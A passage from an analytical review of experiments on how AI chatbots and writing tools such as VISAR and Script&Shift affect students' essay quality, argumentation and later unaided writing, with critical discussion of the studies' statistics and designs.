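| Unaided essay, relevance to the prompt | 0.41† | 0.29 |
| Unaided essay, evidence and examples | 0.31 | 0.43† |
| Unaided essay, accuracy | 0.31 | 0.26 |
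| Unaided essay, organization | 0.24 | 0.24 |

† Statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

In the July results, AI barely improved the essays that students wrote with it (0.17 standard deviations), yet a week later the same students wrote with better style and relevance on their own. In the October results, the aided essays are clearly better (0.34 standard deviations), as they were in the March draft. The later gain in relevance is no longer significant, and students instead improved in their use of evidence. The October analysis leaves out 23 graders who failed a comprehension check, which may explain part of the change.

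Style is the only later gain that is significant in both versions. In the July analysis, however, the human graders' scores showed a clear gain in style, while the language model's scores showed one in accuracy instead. The researchers had planned to treat overall quality as a main outcome and the five separate qualities as secondary ones. The later lead in overall quality is 0.24 standard deviations (p = 0.083). By the usual formula, an experiment needs about 270 students per group to detect an effect of that size reliably, and the Middlebury experiment had about 105.

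Contractor and Reyes ran the essays through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. In the first essays, it flagged 6.6 percent of the comparison group's text as AI-written, and the AI group's share was 22.2 percentage points higher. In the second essays, the difference was 0.7 points. The chatbot's prose therefore accounts for an unknown part of the AI group's lead on the first essay, but not for its lead on the second.

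They also checked whether AI made the essays more alike, using software that gives two texts a score close to 1 when their content is similar. Essays on the same prompt averaged 0.788 in the comparison group, and access to AI changed this by only 0.003. This is only mildly reassuring. All the students had the same introductory reading, and even essays on different prompts about the same topic scored 0.72, so the measure mostly picks up subject matter. It could easily miss several students borrowing the same line of reasoning from ChatGPT.

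A bigger problem for measuring argumentative skill is that the second essay was on the same topic as the first. A student who had written about the barriers to carbon capture might next compare capturing carbon from the open air with capturing it at its source. If she had learned more about carbon capture the week before, she would have more examples to use, and graders would reward her for evidence even if she was no better at connecting it to a claim. The tests suggest that the AI group did know more. Topic knowledge explains a gain in style less directly, although people tend to write more clearly about things they understand.

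The prompts called for some argument. Students had to decide, for instance, which barrier mattered most and defend the choice. But the graders did not separately score warrants or replies to objections, so the AI group could have fallen behind on both without the results showing it.

AI also didn't displace much writing practice. Both groups spent about 33 minutes on the task. The AI group spent a slightly smaller share of that time writing, a difference of less than two minutes, and more of it reading and searching. Losing two minutes of practice is unlikely to make a student worse at arguing, but a student who lets a chatbot write her essays for a year loses far more.

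### Asking for explanations and asking for text

Contractor and Reyes had a research assistant read the ChatGPT conversations and sort the users. Augmentation users had AI explain things or comment on their work, automation users had it do the work, and mixed users did both. The differences below are in standard deviations, compared with students who had no AI:

| | Augmentation | Mixed | Automation |
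|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI users | 61% | 27% | 9% |
| Text flagged as AI-written | 21% | 57% | 86% |
| Aided essay | +0.09 | +0.89† | +1.50† |
| Unaided essay a week later | +0.23 | +0.25 | −0.14 |
| Test right afterwards | +0.34† | +0.58† | +0.29 |
| Test a week later | +0.24 | +0.28 | −0.24 |

Students may learn from AI explanations but not from AI drafting. Contractor and Reyes offer a model that could explain the difference. In their model, an AI tutor makes each minute of reading more productive, whereas an AI that writes the essay removes one of the student's reasons for learning the material.

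The evidence for this is thin. Nine percent of the AI users is about seven students. Their essay lead fell by 1.64 standard deviations between the two sessions, but mostly because their essays no longer contained the chatbot's prose. The −0.14 is a better guide to what they learned, though with so few students it could easily have been positive.

The sorting of users is uncertain too. In July, Contractor and Reyes had a language model do it, and it labeled 49 percent of users as augmentation, 32 percent as automation and 8 percent as mixed. When the research assistant sorted them, the automation group shrank to less than a third of that size and the mixed group more than tripled.

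The results for the mixed users fit poorly with the pessimistic view. The detector flagged more than half of their text, yet a week later they did about as well as the students who had mainly asked for explanations. There were only about 20 mixed users, so this result is at most suggestive, but it fits the idea that students can learn from AI text if they also work on understanding it.

Students also chose how to use the chatbot. Automation users spent about a third less time reading and searching than augmentation users, perhaps because they already cared less about the topic. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that avoided this problem by randomly steering learners toward one way of using the same AI tool. In four of them, steering learners toward explanation or active work raised their later scores, though on tests rather than essays.

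### Practice on cover letters

Lira and colleagues tested a purer form of AI drafting on far more people. They recruited adults online for three experiments, with 2,238, 2,997 and 2,003 participants, most of whom had college degrees. Participants first edited a badly written cover letter and took a short lesson on five principles of professional writing, such as using fewer words and making a text easy to read. They practiced on a second letter, then rewrote a new one without AI. The AI tool rewrote any text they gave it according to the five principles.

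In the first experiment, people who had practiced with the AI tool wrote better final letters than people who had practiced alone, by 0.38 standard deviations. The next day, 87 percent of participants took another test, and the gap was 0.41. The AI group had spent less time practicing (3.7 minutes instead of 4.2), made about a quarter as many keystrokes and reported less effort. Still, 95 percent of them edited the AI's version before submitting it. When Lira and colleagues described the design to 150 other people, almost two-thirds predicted that practicing alone would teach more.

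People who had practiced alone did no better on the next day's test than a third group that hadn't practiced at all (a difference of 0.05, well within chance). Four minutes of solo editing seems to have taught almost nothing, even though the solo group also got one AI-generated suggestion at the end, so the AI had little learning to displace. A student who struggles with an essay for two hours may learn something that using AI would displace.

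In the second experiment, which used tougher comparisons, participants first revised a letter alone. The next day they improved it with the AI tool, with Google, or with comments and a rewrite from one of 49 professional editors, who averaged 25 years' experience. On the final unaided letter, the AI group scored 0.46 standard deviations higher than the Google group and 0.20 higher than the editor group. The AI group had practiced for about as long as the editor group and about a minute less than the Google group.

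The scores on which the AI group beat the editor group came from GPT-4o, which rated how well each letter followed the five principles that the AI tool was built to apply. Its ratings agreed fairly well with human ones (a correlation of 0.70). The AI group had learned to follow the principles more closely, but its letters were no more persuasive than the editor group's. When other people read pairs of letters and chose which applicant to interview, they picked letters from the two groups equally often.

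In the third experiment, some participants could only look at a letter that AI had rewritten, without editing or typing anything. They spent about three minutes less than people practicing alone. On the unaided test, they scored 0.37 standard deviations higher than the solo group, and those who practiced with the tool scored 0.34 higher. In a follow-up the next day with 633 people, the leads over the solo group were 0.32 and 0.29, respectively.

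This result is what the optimistic account predicts if AI text teaches by example. It also means that using the tool had no measurable benefit over reading its output. A good model letter from a teacher might work as well. However, the model letter in this experiment was a rewrite of the flawed letter that the other groups were practicing on, and few teachers have time to write such a rewrite for every student.

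### How far a cover letter resembles an argument

A cover letter makes an argument. The claim is that the employer should interview the applicant, and the grounds are her experience. But the badly written letter already contained that argument, so the participants only had to present it better.

The scoring reflects this, since none of the five principles concerns whether the evidence supports the claim or whether the writer has answered an objection. One principle is that a text should contain no more ideas than it needs. A rater applying it to the essay about the Miner mascot might well prefer a version without the warrant that a mascot should stand for the people who wear it.

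Short sentences and clear headings are also easy to see, so a reader can copy them after one example. Lira and colleagues make a similar point about their own results, warning that the answer to a math problem often doesn't reveal the process that produced it. Arguments fall somewhere in between, because a student can see a good counterargument on the page but not how the writer thought of it. Several examples might teach her what one looks like, but on the next topic she will have to think of one herself.

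The cover-letter experiments therefore give good evidence that AI text can teach the features of a genre, at least for a day. This matters for argumentative essays because a student may not know that she is supposed to answer an objection. The experiments give much weaker evidence that she would learn to find a good objection.

### Two kinds of AI help and no group without it

*The Agency Gap in AI-Supported Writing* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a task closer to academic writing. Its 79 participants were medical and nursing students or recent graduates. Each wrote about 150 words on how a team of nurses had handled a simulated hospital scenario, using a bar chart, a diagram of who had spoken to whom and a map of the ward. Half had a reactive AI agent, which answered only when asked. The others had a proactive agent, which led them through set questions about each picture and commented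 on their replies. Straight afterwards, everyone wrote a similar response about a new scenario, this time without an agent.

With the proactive agent, participants more often connected what they saw to a general idea, such as how teamwork affects stress. With the reactive agent, they mostly asked for facts or confirmed them. But the type of agent made no significant difference to what they wrote alone, so thoughtful chats with an AI tutor may not mean that students will write better without it.

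Participants who knew more about generative AI wrote somewhat better without it. With each additional standard deviation on a test of that knowledge, the odds of a higher mark rose by 11 to 15 percent for critical thinking, use of the visuals and the overall score. Jin and colleagues didn't vary this knowledge experimentally, so the difference may partly reflect general ability.

Because everyone had an agent, the lack of a difference between the two groups could mean that both agents taught people equally well, that both got in the way, or that neither mattered. Participants also wrote nothing without AI beforehand, so there is no baseline for comparison. With about 40 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.63 standard deviations or more, which is larger than any unaided effect that Lira and colleagues found. The proactive agent also had instructions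 not to write the participant's paragraph, so the study provides little evidence about AI drafting.

### The missing essay on a new topic

None of these experiments had students write an argumentative essay alone on a topic they hadn't already studied with AI. Two recent classroom studies are similar but don't do this either, though another study may have.

In *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026), students wrote an essay alone for about half an hour, then had an hour to revise it with one of two randomly assigned chatbots. One diagnosed the argument and asked critical questions, while the other was a general educational chatbot. Both had instructions not to supply answers or essay text. Random assignment makes the comparison between the chatbots fair, but the session ended with a questionnaire, not a second essay. The study can therefore show how students revised one argument with help, but not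 whether they would build a better argument next time.

*Moving Beyond Review* (2026) randomly assigned 45 students to a writing tool with AI support for planning and drafting, and 48 to the same tool without it, then brought students back up to a week later. But the students were doing reflective writing, in which they examine their own experience, and a student can do that well without answering someone who disagrees with her.

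## Experiments on when the help comes and what form it takes

Teachers who allow AI must decide when students may use it and what it may do for them, and five experiments bear on that decision. The experiments mostly measure essays that people wrote with AI available, so they are better evidence of how well people write with AI than of their argumentative skill. Only one later had AI users write without it, in a final session that 18 people attended.

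### The first ten minutes or the last ten

In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) tested the timing of LLM help with 393 American adults recruited online. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind ChatGPT.) Each participant played a city council member. In the scenario, a company that has contaminated the local water offers the city $19 million to deal with the problem if the city drops its lawsuits and gives up future claims.

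Participants had seven documents, including a leaked estimate of the cleanup costs, a campaign group's pamphlet against the deal and a trade union's resolution in favor of it. One document, an interview with the company's founder on his 90th birthday, was irrelevant. Participants wrote an essay defending their decision using only these documents, so their prior knowledge mattered little.

Zhi and colleagues randomly assigned participants either 10 or 30 minutes. In a pilot without a time limit, people had taken about 20 minutes on average. The researchers also randomly assigned participants to have access to a chatbot (GPT-4o, with the documents loaded) for the first third of their time, the last third, all of it, or none of it. This made eight groups, most with about 50 people.

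A language model marked the essays against a list of valid arguments the documents support. An essay earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each comment on whether a source could be trusted. It lost a point for each fabrication, writing error or repeated argument. The score therefore rewards the number of arguments and the use of sources, but gives no separate credit for a warrant or for a reply to an objection. One of the researchers marked 100 essays by hand, and those marks mostly matched the model's.

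| Chatbot available | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | Gain from extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | +0.71 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | +1.22 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | +3.91 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | +3.01 |

With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start did best, but with 30 minutes the order reversed, and people who started alone did best. The effect of when the chatbot was available depended on how much time people had, a statistically significant interaction (p < 0.001).

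The differences between individual groups are less certain. At 30 minutes, no two groups differed significantly in their essay scores. Zhi and colleagues write in their abstract that early access "impaired" performance when students had enough time, which is a stronger claim than these comparisons support. Judging by the standard errors, the gap of 1.25 points between early access and no access is about 0.4 standard deviations. An experiment would need nearly 90 people per group to detect a gap of that size reliably.

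The average score of the two groups that started with the chatbot differs from that of the two groups that started alone by about 1.2 points, with a standard error of about 0.4. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, but combining groups after seeing their scores can easily make noise look like a pattern. The gap is a good reason to repeat the experiment with more people.

The 10-minute results need similar care because early and continuous access did significantly better than late access, but not significantly better than no chatbot. Late access may have come too late, since it left people little more than three minutes with the chatbot, and 38 percent of them reported making little or no use of it.

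### Why starting with the chatbot might waste the extra time

The early and late groups with 30 minutes both had the same chatbot for 10 minutes and worked alone for 20, so they differed only in the order. If the order matters, starting with the chatbot must affect the work people do after it closes.

Zhi and colleagues suggest that the chatbot's first answers anchored people to certain documents and ideas, making them less inclined to look further. The viewing logs fit this explanation. Among people given 30 minutes, those who had the chatbot throughout opened an average of 2.4 documents while writing, while those who never had it opened 3.6. A ninth-grader who first asks a chatbot to sum up the mascot debate might likewise read less of the student council's poll, though she could also have more time to think about it.

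The researchers also report that the extra 20 minutes brought people who started with the chatbot almost no additional arguments of their own (0.28 with early access and 0.07 with continuous access), while the late group gained 1.80 and the group without a chatbot 2.10. This comparison is weaker than it looks because Zhi and colleagues counted an argument as someone's own only if the chatbot had not also given it. With continuous access, the chatbot gave an average of 3.5 valid arguments in 10 minutes and 6.7 in 30, so the longer people chatted, the more likely an argument they had found themselves would not count as their own. In the group without a chatbot, every argument counted as the writer's own.

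Few people pasted the chatbot's text into their essays. Even with 30 minutes, only 12 to 15 percent of those with access did, and the early and continuous groups mostly described using the chatbot to check and clarify the documents' contents. If starting with AI does narrow people's arguments, it can apparently do so even when they write every sentence themselves, so a school that bans AI drafting but encourages students to begin with an AI summary would not avoid the problem.

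### Bringing in the other side

Zhi and colleagues measured myside bias as the difference between the number of valid arguments for the deal and the number against it. An essay with four arguments on one side and one on the other scores 3, and an evenly divided essay scores 0. Among people given 30 minutes, those with late access to a chatbot averaged 3.42, significantly lower than the 4.41 average for those without one.

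People with continuous access scored even lower, at 3.34. But they also made fewer arguments in total, which limits how lopsided an essay can be, and Zhi and colleagues attribute the lower score to this.

Some arithmetic shows how much the explanations differ. If every argument counts as either for or against, then adding the myside score to the total number of arguments and halving the result gives the average number on the essay's main side. Subtracting instead of adding gives the number on the other side. For the 30-minute groups, the results are:

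| Chatbot available | All arguments | Myside score | Main side | Other side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 4.56 | 3.79 | 4.2 | 0.4 |
| Throughout | 4.42 | 3.34 | 3.9 | 0.5 |
| Last third | 5.25 | 3.42 | 4.3 | 0.9 |
| Never | 5.12 | 4.41 | 4.8 | 0.4 |

Continuous access lowered the myside score mostly because people wrote fewer arguments for their own position. Late access raised the number of opposing arguments from about 0.4 to 0.9 per essay, while the total number of arguments stayed about the same. This increase is the clearest sign in these five experiments that AI can bring opposing reasons into an essay.

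Extra time alone did little to increase the number of opposing arguments people included. People without a chatbot averaged about 2.8 arguments for their main side in 10 minutes and 4.8 in 30, but their opposing arguments rose only from about 0.3 to 0.4.

The researchers had saved each essay just before the chatbot opened, so they could see what people added afterward. Of the 48 people with late access and 30 minutes, 15 made their essays more balanced. Eight of the 15 had argued only against the deal, and they added about two arguments each in its favor that the chatbot had also given. One participant, who had already decided and written the essay, asked the chatbot, "Should the city accept or reject Hallman's $19 million offer?" (Hallman is the company.) The chatbot listed pros and cons, and the participant added a sentence on the pros in wording close to the chatbot's.

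That participant's score improved because the essay now mentioned the other side's points. It would have improved just as much whether or not the participant answered them, yet a writing teacher most wants to see them answered. If a student reports that alumni love the Miner but doesn't respond to that point, the myside score improves even though the essay may become less convincing.

The opposing arguments were also already in the documents people had, and the chatbot pointed them to reasons they had not used. A classmate or a checklist might have done the same. Most school essays don't come with such documents, so the student has to imagine what someone who disagrees would say. Zhi and colleagues didn't set a second essay, so we don't know whether people who received opposing arguments this time would look for them next time.

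### What people remembered

After the essay, participants summarized the main idea of each document from memory, without the documents or the chatbot, for up to seven points. With 30 minutes for the essay, people who never had the chatbot scored 2.99, significantly higher than the 2.03 for those with continuous access. Late access scored 2.56 and early access 2.23, and the difference between early access and no access was just short of significant. With only 10 minutes, every group, including the one without the chatbot, scored around 2, about the same as people who had the chatbot for the full 30 minutes.

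At Middlebury, by contrast, students with AI scored higher on the tests that followed. The tasks may explain the difference. The Middlebury students had to learn about an unfamiliar subject, and a chatbot could explain it faster than a search engine. In the council task, people already had the information, and the chatbot let them avoid reading it.

Judging a source is closer to arguing than recalling documents is. People with 30 minutes and continuous access to a chatbot correctly rated the trustworthiness of 34 percent of the documents, compared with 44 percent for people without one. Zhi and colleagues advise caution about this result because the differences were modest and the timing of access had no clear effect on how well people judged the documents' relevance or stance. Timing also made no difference to their scores on true-or-false questions about the facts.

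The best-known experiment on AI and essays also focuses on memory. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) divided 54 people into three groups of 18, which wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine, or with no tools. Each person wrote in the same condition for three sessions. The researchers recorded participants' brain activity with electroencephalography (EEG), which uses electrodes on the scalp, and interviewed them after each session.

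People who had used ChatGPT struggled to quote from essays they had finished minutes earlier, and they felt the least ownership of them. EEG recordings showed that connectivity, or how closely the signals at different electrodes are related, was weakest in the ChatGPT group, stronger in the search engine group, and strongest in the group without tools. Kosmyna and colleagues interpret this pattern as a decline in mental activity as tools do more of the work. The paper's subtitle refers to an "accumulation of cognitive debt", the idea that saving effort now weakens people's thinking later.

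The quoting result is plausible but limited. Because of the generation effect, someone who pasted in a sentence from ChatGPT should find it harder to recite than one they wrote themselves. In *Comment on*, a critique of the experiment, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) add that AI sentences may be more complex and therefore harder to repeat. They also doubt that reciting a sentence measures learning, since understanding matters more. Kosmyna and colleagues asked participants about their arguments, and the answers would have been far more informative, but according to the critique they didn't report them.

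The search engine group also quoted from its own essays about as well as the group without tools. If using any external tool built up cognitive debt, as the EEG interpretation implies, the search engine group should have shown some of it.

### What the brain recordings can support

Stanković and colleagues object to the EEG analysis for several reasons. The study's researchers counted pairs of electrodes whose signals were significantly more closely related in one group than in another. This count compares groups and doesn't measure how active anyone's brain was overall. In one frequency range, the beta band, the ChatGPT group even had more of these connections than the group without tools. Weaker connectivity could also come from a change in strategy or attention, or from lower motivation, rather than from less thought about the argument.

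The researchers also ran up to 1,000 analyses without making clear how they chose them or how consistently they corrected for running so many. If none of the effects existed, 1,000 tests at the usual 5 percent threshold would still produce about 50 false positives.

Stanković and colleagues calculate that the experiment needed about 159 participants to have a 95 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. For the more common standard of 80 percent, it would have needed roughly 100, still nearly twice as many as it had.

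The fourth session attracted the most attention because people who had used ChatGPT now wrote without it. Those who had written without tools now used ChatGPT. Only 18 people took part, half the number originally in those two groups. Kosmyna and colleagues report that the former ChatGPT users had reduced connectivity in the alpha and beta bands, which they interpret as under-engagement. The people who switched to ChatGPT remembered more and showed activity across more of the brain.

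The session is weak evidence that the council result, in which AI after solo work did better than solo work after AI, also holds over months. This is mainly because everyone in the session who had practiced alone was now using ChatGPT, so the researchers could not compare former ChatGPT users writing alone with people who had always written alone. Participants also wrote to prompts they had already seen, which makes the session a poor test of transfer. The memory finding is doubtful too. Stanković and colleagues point out that the results section reports more accurate quoting by the people who had given up ChatGPT, while the discussion reports the opposite.

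On the project page for *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, which credits Kosmyna and Hauptmann, the researchers call the study preliminary and note that it had not been peer reviewed when they released it in June 2025. They list the small sample from a few neighboring institutions as a limitation, and note that they did not separate stages such as generating ideas and writing sentences. The experiment therefore offers no evidence on whether an AI outline affects people differently from an AI paragraph.

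These objections leave a fairly modest finding. People who write with ChatGPT seem to remember less of the wording of their essays, at least when they try to quote it minutes later. Showing that using it made them worse at thinking or arguing would require a different experiment.

### A chat window, separate helpers or three prompts

The experiment by Siddiqui and colleagues most directly tests the form of the help. It compared Script&Shift with a chat assistant and with writing alone in a plain editor. In a chat window, the student has to phrase every request herself and move the text into her essay by hand. In Script&Shift, she writes in movable sections and can call on AI helpers with fixed jobs. The essay task came from an American high school exam for college credit and asked for 800 to 1,000 words on advertising.

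The raters coded plain paraphrase of a source as knowledge telling and sorted signs of knowledge transforming into five kinds. Script&Shift users did better than chat assistant users on analysis and evaluation, but not on combining sources, applying them to the real world or elaborating on them. Combining sources is arguably the most important of the five for argument, since a writer who can't relate two conflicting documents has trouble defending a position based on both.

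Six codes and three pairs of groups give 18 possible comparisons, of which about one would come out significant by chance. The smallest p-value Siddiqui and colleagues report for these codes is 0.007, which would not be significant after a strict correction for 18 tests. The gain in analysis is the most credible finding because Script&Shift users did better on it than both other groups.

Essay marks averaged 5.34 for Script&Shift, 5.04 for the plain editor and 4.52 for the chat assistant. The gap between the two AI tools is about 0.3 standard deviations, but with 30 students per group, the experiment could reliably detect only gaps more than twice that size. It therefore doesn't establish whether structured help produces better essays than a chat window.

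Students in the Script&Shift group who used the tool more also showed more signs of knowledge transforming (a correlation of 0.61), while the chat group showed no such relationship. The helpers may have prompted more thought, but keen students could equally have both written more and clicked more, since Siddiqui and colleagues did not control how much anyone used the tool.

The students who showed the most knowledge transforming tended to ask the AI to evaluate text they already had, while those who showed the least mainly asked it to expand their text. The students chose their own prompts, so this difference may reflect how well they could already write. As in the council experiment, though, the more successful use of AI began with the writer's own work.

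Script&Shift also left students with a much stronger sense of agency, or of directing their own work. On a seven-point scale, they rated their comfort with publishing the essay in their own name at 5.90 on average, compared with 4.90 for students writing alone and 3.21 for chat users. Yet chat users gave an average rating of 6.10 to the statement that the essay had kept their original voice. Students may have taken the two questions to be about different things, since it is hard to see why else someone would recognize her voice in an essay but be reluctant to sign it. A sense of agency may make students more willing to write, which would matter over a school year, but Siddiqui and colleagues did not test that.

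A simpler way to change the form of help is to limit it. Christenson, de Langis and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior*, asked 24 students to write about whether college students should choose courses by interest or by job prospects. They randomly assigned eight to work without AI, eight to have unlimited access to a chatbot, and eight to send it at most three prompts. The limited chatbot also kept its replies under 100 words and had instructions to give general guidance, so the prompt limit was not the only difference.

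Average marks were almost identical, at 88.7 percent without AI, 88.4 with limited access and 89.4 with unlimited access. Students limited to three prompts used a larger share of them for major revisions, while students with unlimited prompts more often asked for small wording changes. Five of the eight students with limited access would have submitted the essay as their own work, compared with two of the eight with unlimited access. A difference of three students is too small to support a policy of capping prompts, and Christenson and colleagues present the experiment as a pilot.

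In the same study, students with unlimited access to AI took longer to finish than those without it (30.4 minutes on average versus 22.5), so AI does not always save time. Most students in both AI groups began writing before they consulted the chatbot, even though nobody required them to.

### Training students to give reasons

A school could prepare the students instead of changing the AI. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) describes a trial with more than 1,000 first-year students at Bocconi University in Italy. OpenAI collaborated on the research and has an interest in the result because it makes ChatGPT. The students had to recommend ways to market the university's merchandise store. This task is closer to a business proposal than to an argumentative essay, but a good recommendation also needs reasons.

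The researchers randomly assigned class periods to four conditions: access to ChatGPT, a training exercise in causal reasoning, both, or neither. The exercise, which did not involve AI, used a game and examples to teach students to link causes to effects and explain why a solution might or might not work. Assigning whole periods makes the trial less informative than its size suggests, and OpenAI does not state how many periods there were.

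Students with ChatGPT scored almost a point higher on a five-point scale. Their answers contained more ideas, followed a clearer logic and were closer to those of three experts. The training exercise did not raise marks, but students who had done it explained more clearly what would make their ideas succeed or fail, and as a group they came up with a wider range of ideas. Students who had both ChatGPT and the exercise got the higher marks and matched the range of ideas from students who had only done the exercise.

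In Toulmin's terms, explaining why an idea should work supplies a warrant, and explaining when it would fail states a condition of exception. The reasoning lesson improved both, but the graders scored only how well the recommendations would raise awareness and use of the store. A teacher who relied on those scores would conclude that ChatGPT helped and the lesson was useless.

The trial gives some reason to think that schools can combine AI with teaching that makes students explain themselves. It gives no evidence that ChatGPT taught the students anything, since OpenAI reports only the work they did with it available. The effect of the training is easier to interpret as learning because some students applied the training without AI, but they did so on only one assignment, and OpenAI reports no delayed test.

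### Outlines and counterarguments as separate treatments

None of these five experiments isolated the effect of an AI outline or an AI counterargument. Script&Shift combines brainstorming with elaboration and feedback. The late group in the council experiment could ask for opposing reasons, but also for summaries, reassurance or finished text, and 31 percent described using the chatbot mainly to reassure themselves about arguments they had already formed. The lower myside score is therefore the effect of late access to a chatbot, which only some people used to look for opposing arguments.

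Developers can narrow the help further, as with the counterargument prompts in the writing tool VISAR. An experiment could show every student the same objection to the mascot essay, half of them before they write and half after a first draft. This would separate the effect of timing from the effect of whatever else students choose to ask the AI. If the students then wrote the phone essay without AI, researchers could see whether either group had started to look for objections unprompted.

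## A university course that used AI outlines, counterarguments and drafts

VISAR, an AI writing tool, offers outlines, counterarguments and drafts as separate functions and logs each use, so researchers can see which kinds of help accompany stronger arguments. *Lessons from Real-World Deployment of a Cognition-Preserving Writing Tool* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports on its use by 49 students in a first-year writing course at the University of Notre Dame, in the American Midwest. Three sections of the course each had the tool for one week. The study was not an experiment, because students chose which functions to use and no section went without the tool.

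The week came about two-thirds of the way through the semester. Each student had already written a first draft of an argumentative essay on a topic that mattered to them, such as a campus policy. In a 75-minute class, the instructor demonstrated VISAR, and the students then used it however they liked to rethink and revise their essays.

### An argument laid out as a map

VISAR shows the essay in a text editor and as a map of boxes and lines beside it. Each box holds one piece of the argument, and each line shows how two pieces relate. For the mascot essay, the ninth-grader might have one box for her claim that the school should replace the Miner, another for the student council's poll, linked as support, and another for the mining families' objection, linked as an attack. When she edits either the text or the map, the other changes to match.

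The AI can help in three ways. One is elaboration, in which the student selects her claim and the AI lists broad themes, such as school spirit or local history. She picks some, gets specific points under each, and adds the ones she wants to the map, so the outline is made of AI-generated points that she chose.

The second kind of help, which the developers call "sparks", applies to a single passage. The student clicks on the passage and asks for supporting evidence, counterarguments or logical weaknesses.

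VISAR can also turn the map into prose. Zhang, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2023), who introduced the tool in *VISAR*, intended these drafts to show the form and flow of an essay, but not to be reliable on factual detail. They compare the drafts to a designer's prototypes. A writer can see where a plan leads and change it before taking the time to write it up.

These functions overlap more than their names suggest, because in the original version of VISAR a request for a spark could end in AI drafting. A student who accepted a counterargument could have VISAR write it up and insert the paragraph into her essay. If she accepted a criticism, she could replace her passage with a corrected one.

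The original version also had no box for a warrant, so the ninth-grader could link the poll to her claim without writing that a mascot should represent the people who wear it.

Zhang and colleagues tested VISAR on 12 students, most of whom considered themselves advanced writers. Each spent 20 minutes planning an essay with VISAR, 20 with a plain text editor and 20 with an editor connected to GPT-3.5. The students found VISAR the most helpful for coming up with points and organizing them. But two writing instructors, who didn't know which tool each draft came from, gave the VISAR drafts 5.2 out of 10 for logic and organization, compared with 6.9 for the plain editor and 6.8 for the GPT editor. One draft read like "a series of mini-essays collated together without any transitions or framing".

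The students' main job was to produce an outline, so nobody expected polished drafts. But a low score for organization is a concern because the tool was meant to help with that. One student liked the feeling of progress: "I only have like four nodes, but here's a whole starting essay". A student who feels that way may see little reason to improve the plan.

### What students used most

At Notre Dame, Yang and colleagues logged these actions across 66 writing sessions:

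| Action | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Editing the text in a box on the map | 998 | 63% |
| Adding, deleting or rearranging boxes and lines | 118 | 7% |
| Asking for elaboration | 163 | 10% |
| Asking for evidence (spark) | 106 | 7% |
| Asking for counterarguments (spark) | 51 | 3% |
| Asking for logical weaknesses (spark) | 45 | 3% |
| Regenerating draft text | 95 | 6% |

Map work made up about 71 percent of the actions, sparks 13 percent and draft regeneration 6 percent. Yang and colleagues conclude that students "naturally choose" to plan and think when a tool supports it, rather than have AI write for them.

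The 71 to 6 margin makes the result look more clear-cut than it is, because changing a few words in a box counts as one action, the same as having the AI rewrite a passage. Excluding map work, students made 460 requests to the AI, of which 95 (21 percent) were for new draft text. They asked for ideas, evidence or criticism nearly four times as often. This still supports Yang and colleagues' conclusion, but by a smaller margin.

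The circumstances also favored planning. The instructor had just demonstrated the tool, the map was always on screen, and students who already have a draft have less reason to request another. VISAR could not log text that students got from ChatGPT in another window. The logs are good evidence that students will use planning features that a teacher introduces in class, but little evidence of what the same students would do at home the night before a deadline with an ordinary chatbot.

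Use also varied widely. Sessions averaged 23.4 actions with a standard deviation of 36.8, so a few very busy sessions pulled up the average. Yang and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to group sessions by pattern of use. In the largest group (40 sessions), students used the tool lightly, mostly to get ideas. In 22 sessions, they combined the map, sparks and generated drafts. In the other four, they reworked the map intensively and did little else.

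Yang and colleagues describe these groups as types of student, such as "Strategic Scaffolders", but the algorithm sorted sessions, so a student with two sessions could belong to two groups. The claim in the paper's subtitle that students "actively engage" with planning and critical thinking features fits the 22 sessions well, but a typical session was closer to a quick search for ideas.

### Which kinds of help went with stronger arguments

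An outside teacher with more than ten years' experience scored the essays on five qualities based on Toulmin's model. The separate scores for warrants and opposing views are the study's most useful feature, because few other studies of AI drafting provide them.

Yang and colleagues then used multiple regression, which estimates how scores differ between essays whose writers differed in one kind of use but were alike in the other three. The table shows the difference in points that went with one standard deviation more of each kind of use:

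| | Claim | Evidence | Warrant | Opposing views | Progression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 3.95 | 4.57 | 4.19 | 2.62 | 3.51 |
| Elaboration | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.18 | −0.29 | −0.19 |
| Sparks | +0.88† | +0.44† | +0.24 | +0.09 | +0.64† |
| Draft regeneration | −0.90† | −0.32† | −0.47† | −0.05 | −0.68† |
| Map work | +0.15 | +0.09 | +0.57† | +0.79† | −0.19 |

† Statistically significant at the 5 percent level. "Progression" is how well the argument develops from one section to the next.

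Among students who used elaboration, sparks and the map equally, those who regenerated drafts more often by one standard deviation tended to score 0.90 points lower on their claims. The same increase in spark use went with a claim score 0.88 points higher. Nine of the 20 estimates are significant, and chance alone would produce about one, so there is probably a real pattern.

The two largest effects on claims almost cancel out. The regressions predict that a student one standard deviation above average in sparks, regeneration and map work would score only 0.13 points above average on her claim (0.88 − 0.90 + 0.15). Yang and colleagues present the sessions that combined these functions as the model of strategic use, but in the regressions, combining them is associated with only slightly better claims.

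To explain why regeneration is associated with weaker essays, Yang and colleagues suggest that it may replace the student's own reasoning, as the pessimistic account predicts. The data also fit at least two other explanations.

Weaker writers may regenerate drafts more often because they know their drafts aren't working. This kind of self-selection affects any comparison of heavy and light users. Du and Yu (2026), in *Does low confidence drive reliance on AI, or does reliance erode confidence?*, followed 387 students of Chinese language and literature for a year and found that when a student's confidence in creative writing fell, her reliance on AI tended to rise afterward. The study looked at confidence in creative writing rather than skill in argument, but something similar could easily happen in a writing course.

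The other explanation is that the generated text was poor. VISAR's drafts are rough by design, and instructors in the 2023 study had complained about how the drafts were organized. An essay with more of that text could score lower even if its writer had thought just as hard. With sparks, the generated text could instead have raised scores, since VISAR may have written some of the passages that earned students credit for a clear claim.

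The regressions don't adjust for the students' earlier writing. Using their first-draft scores as a baseline could have helped to separate these explanations.
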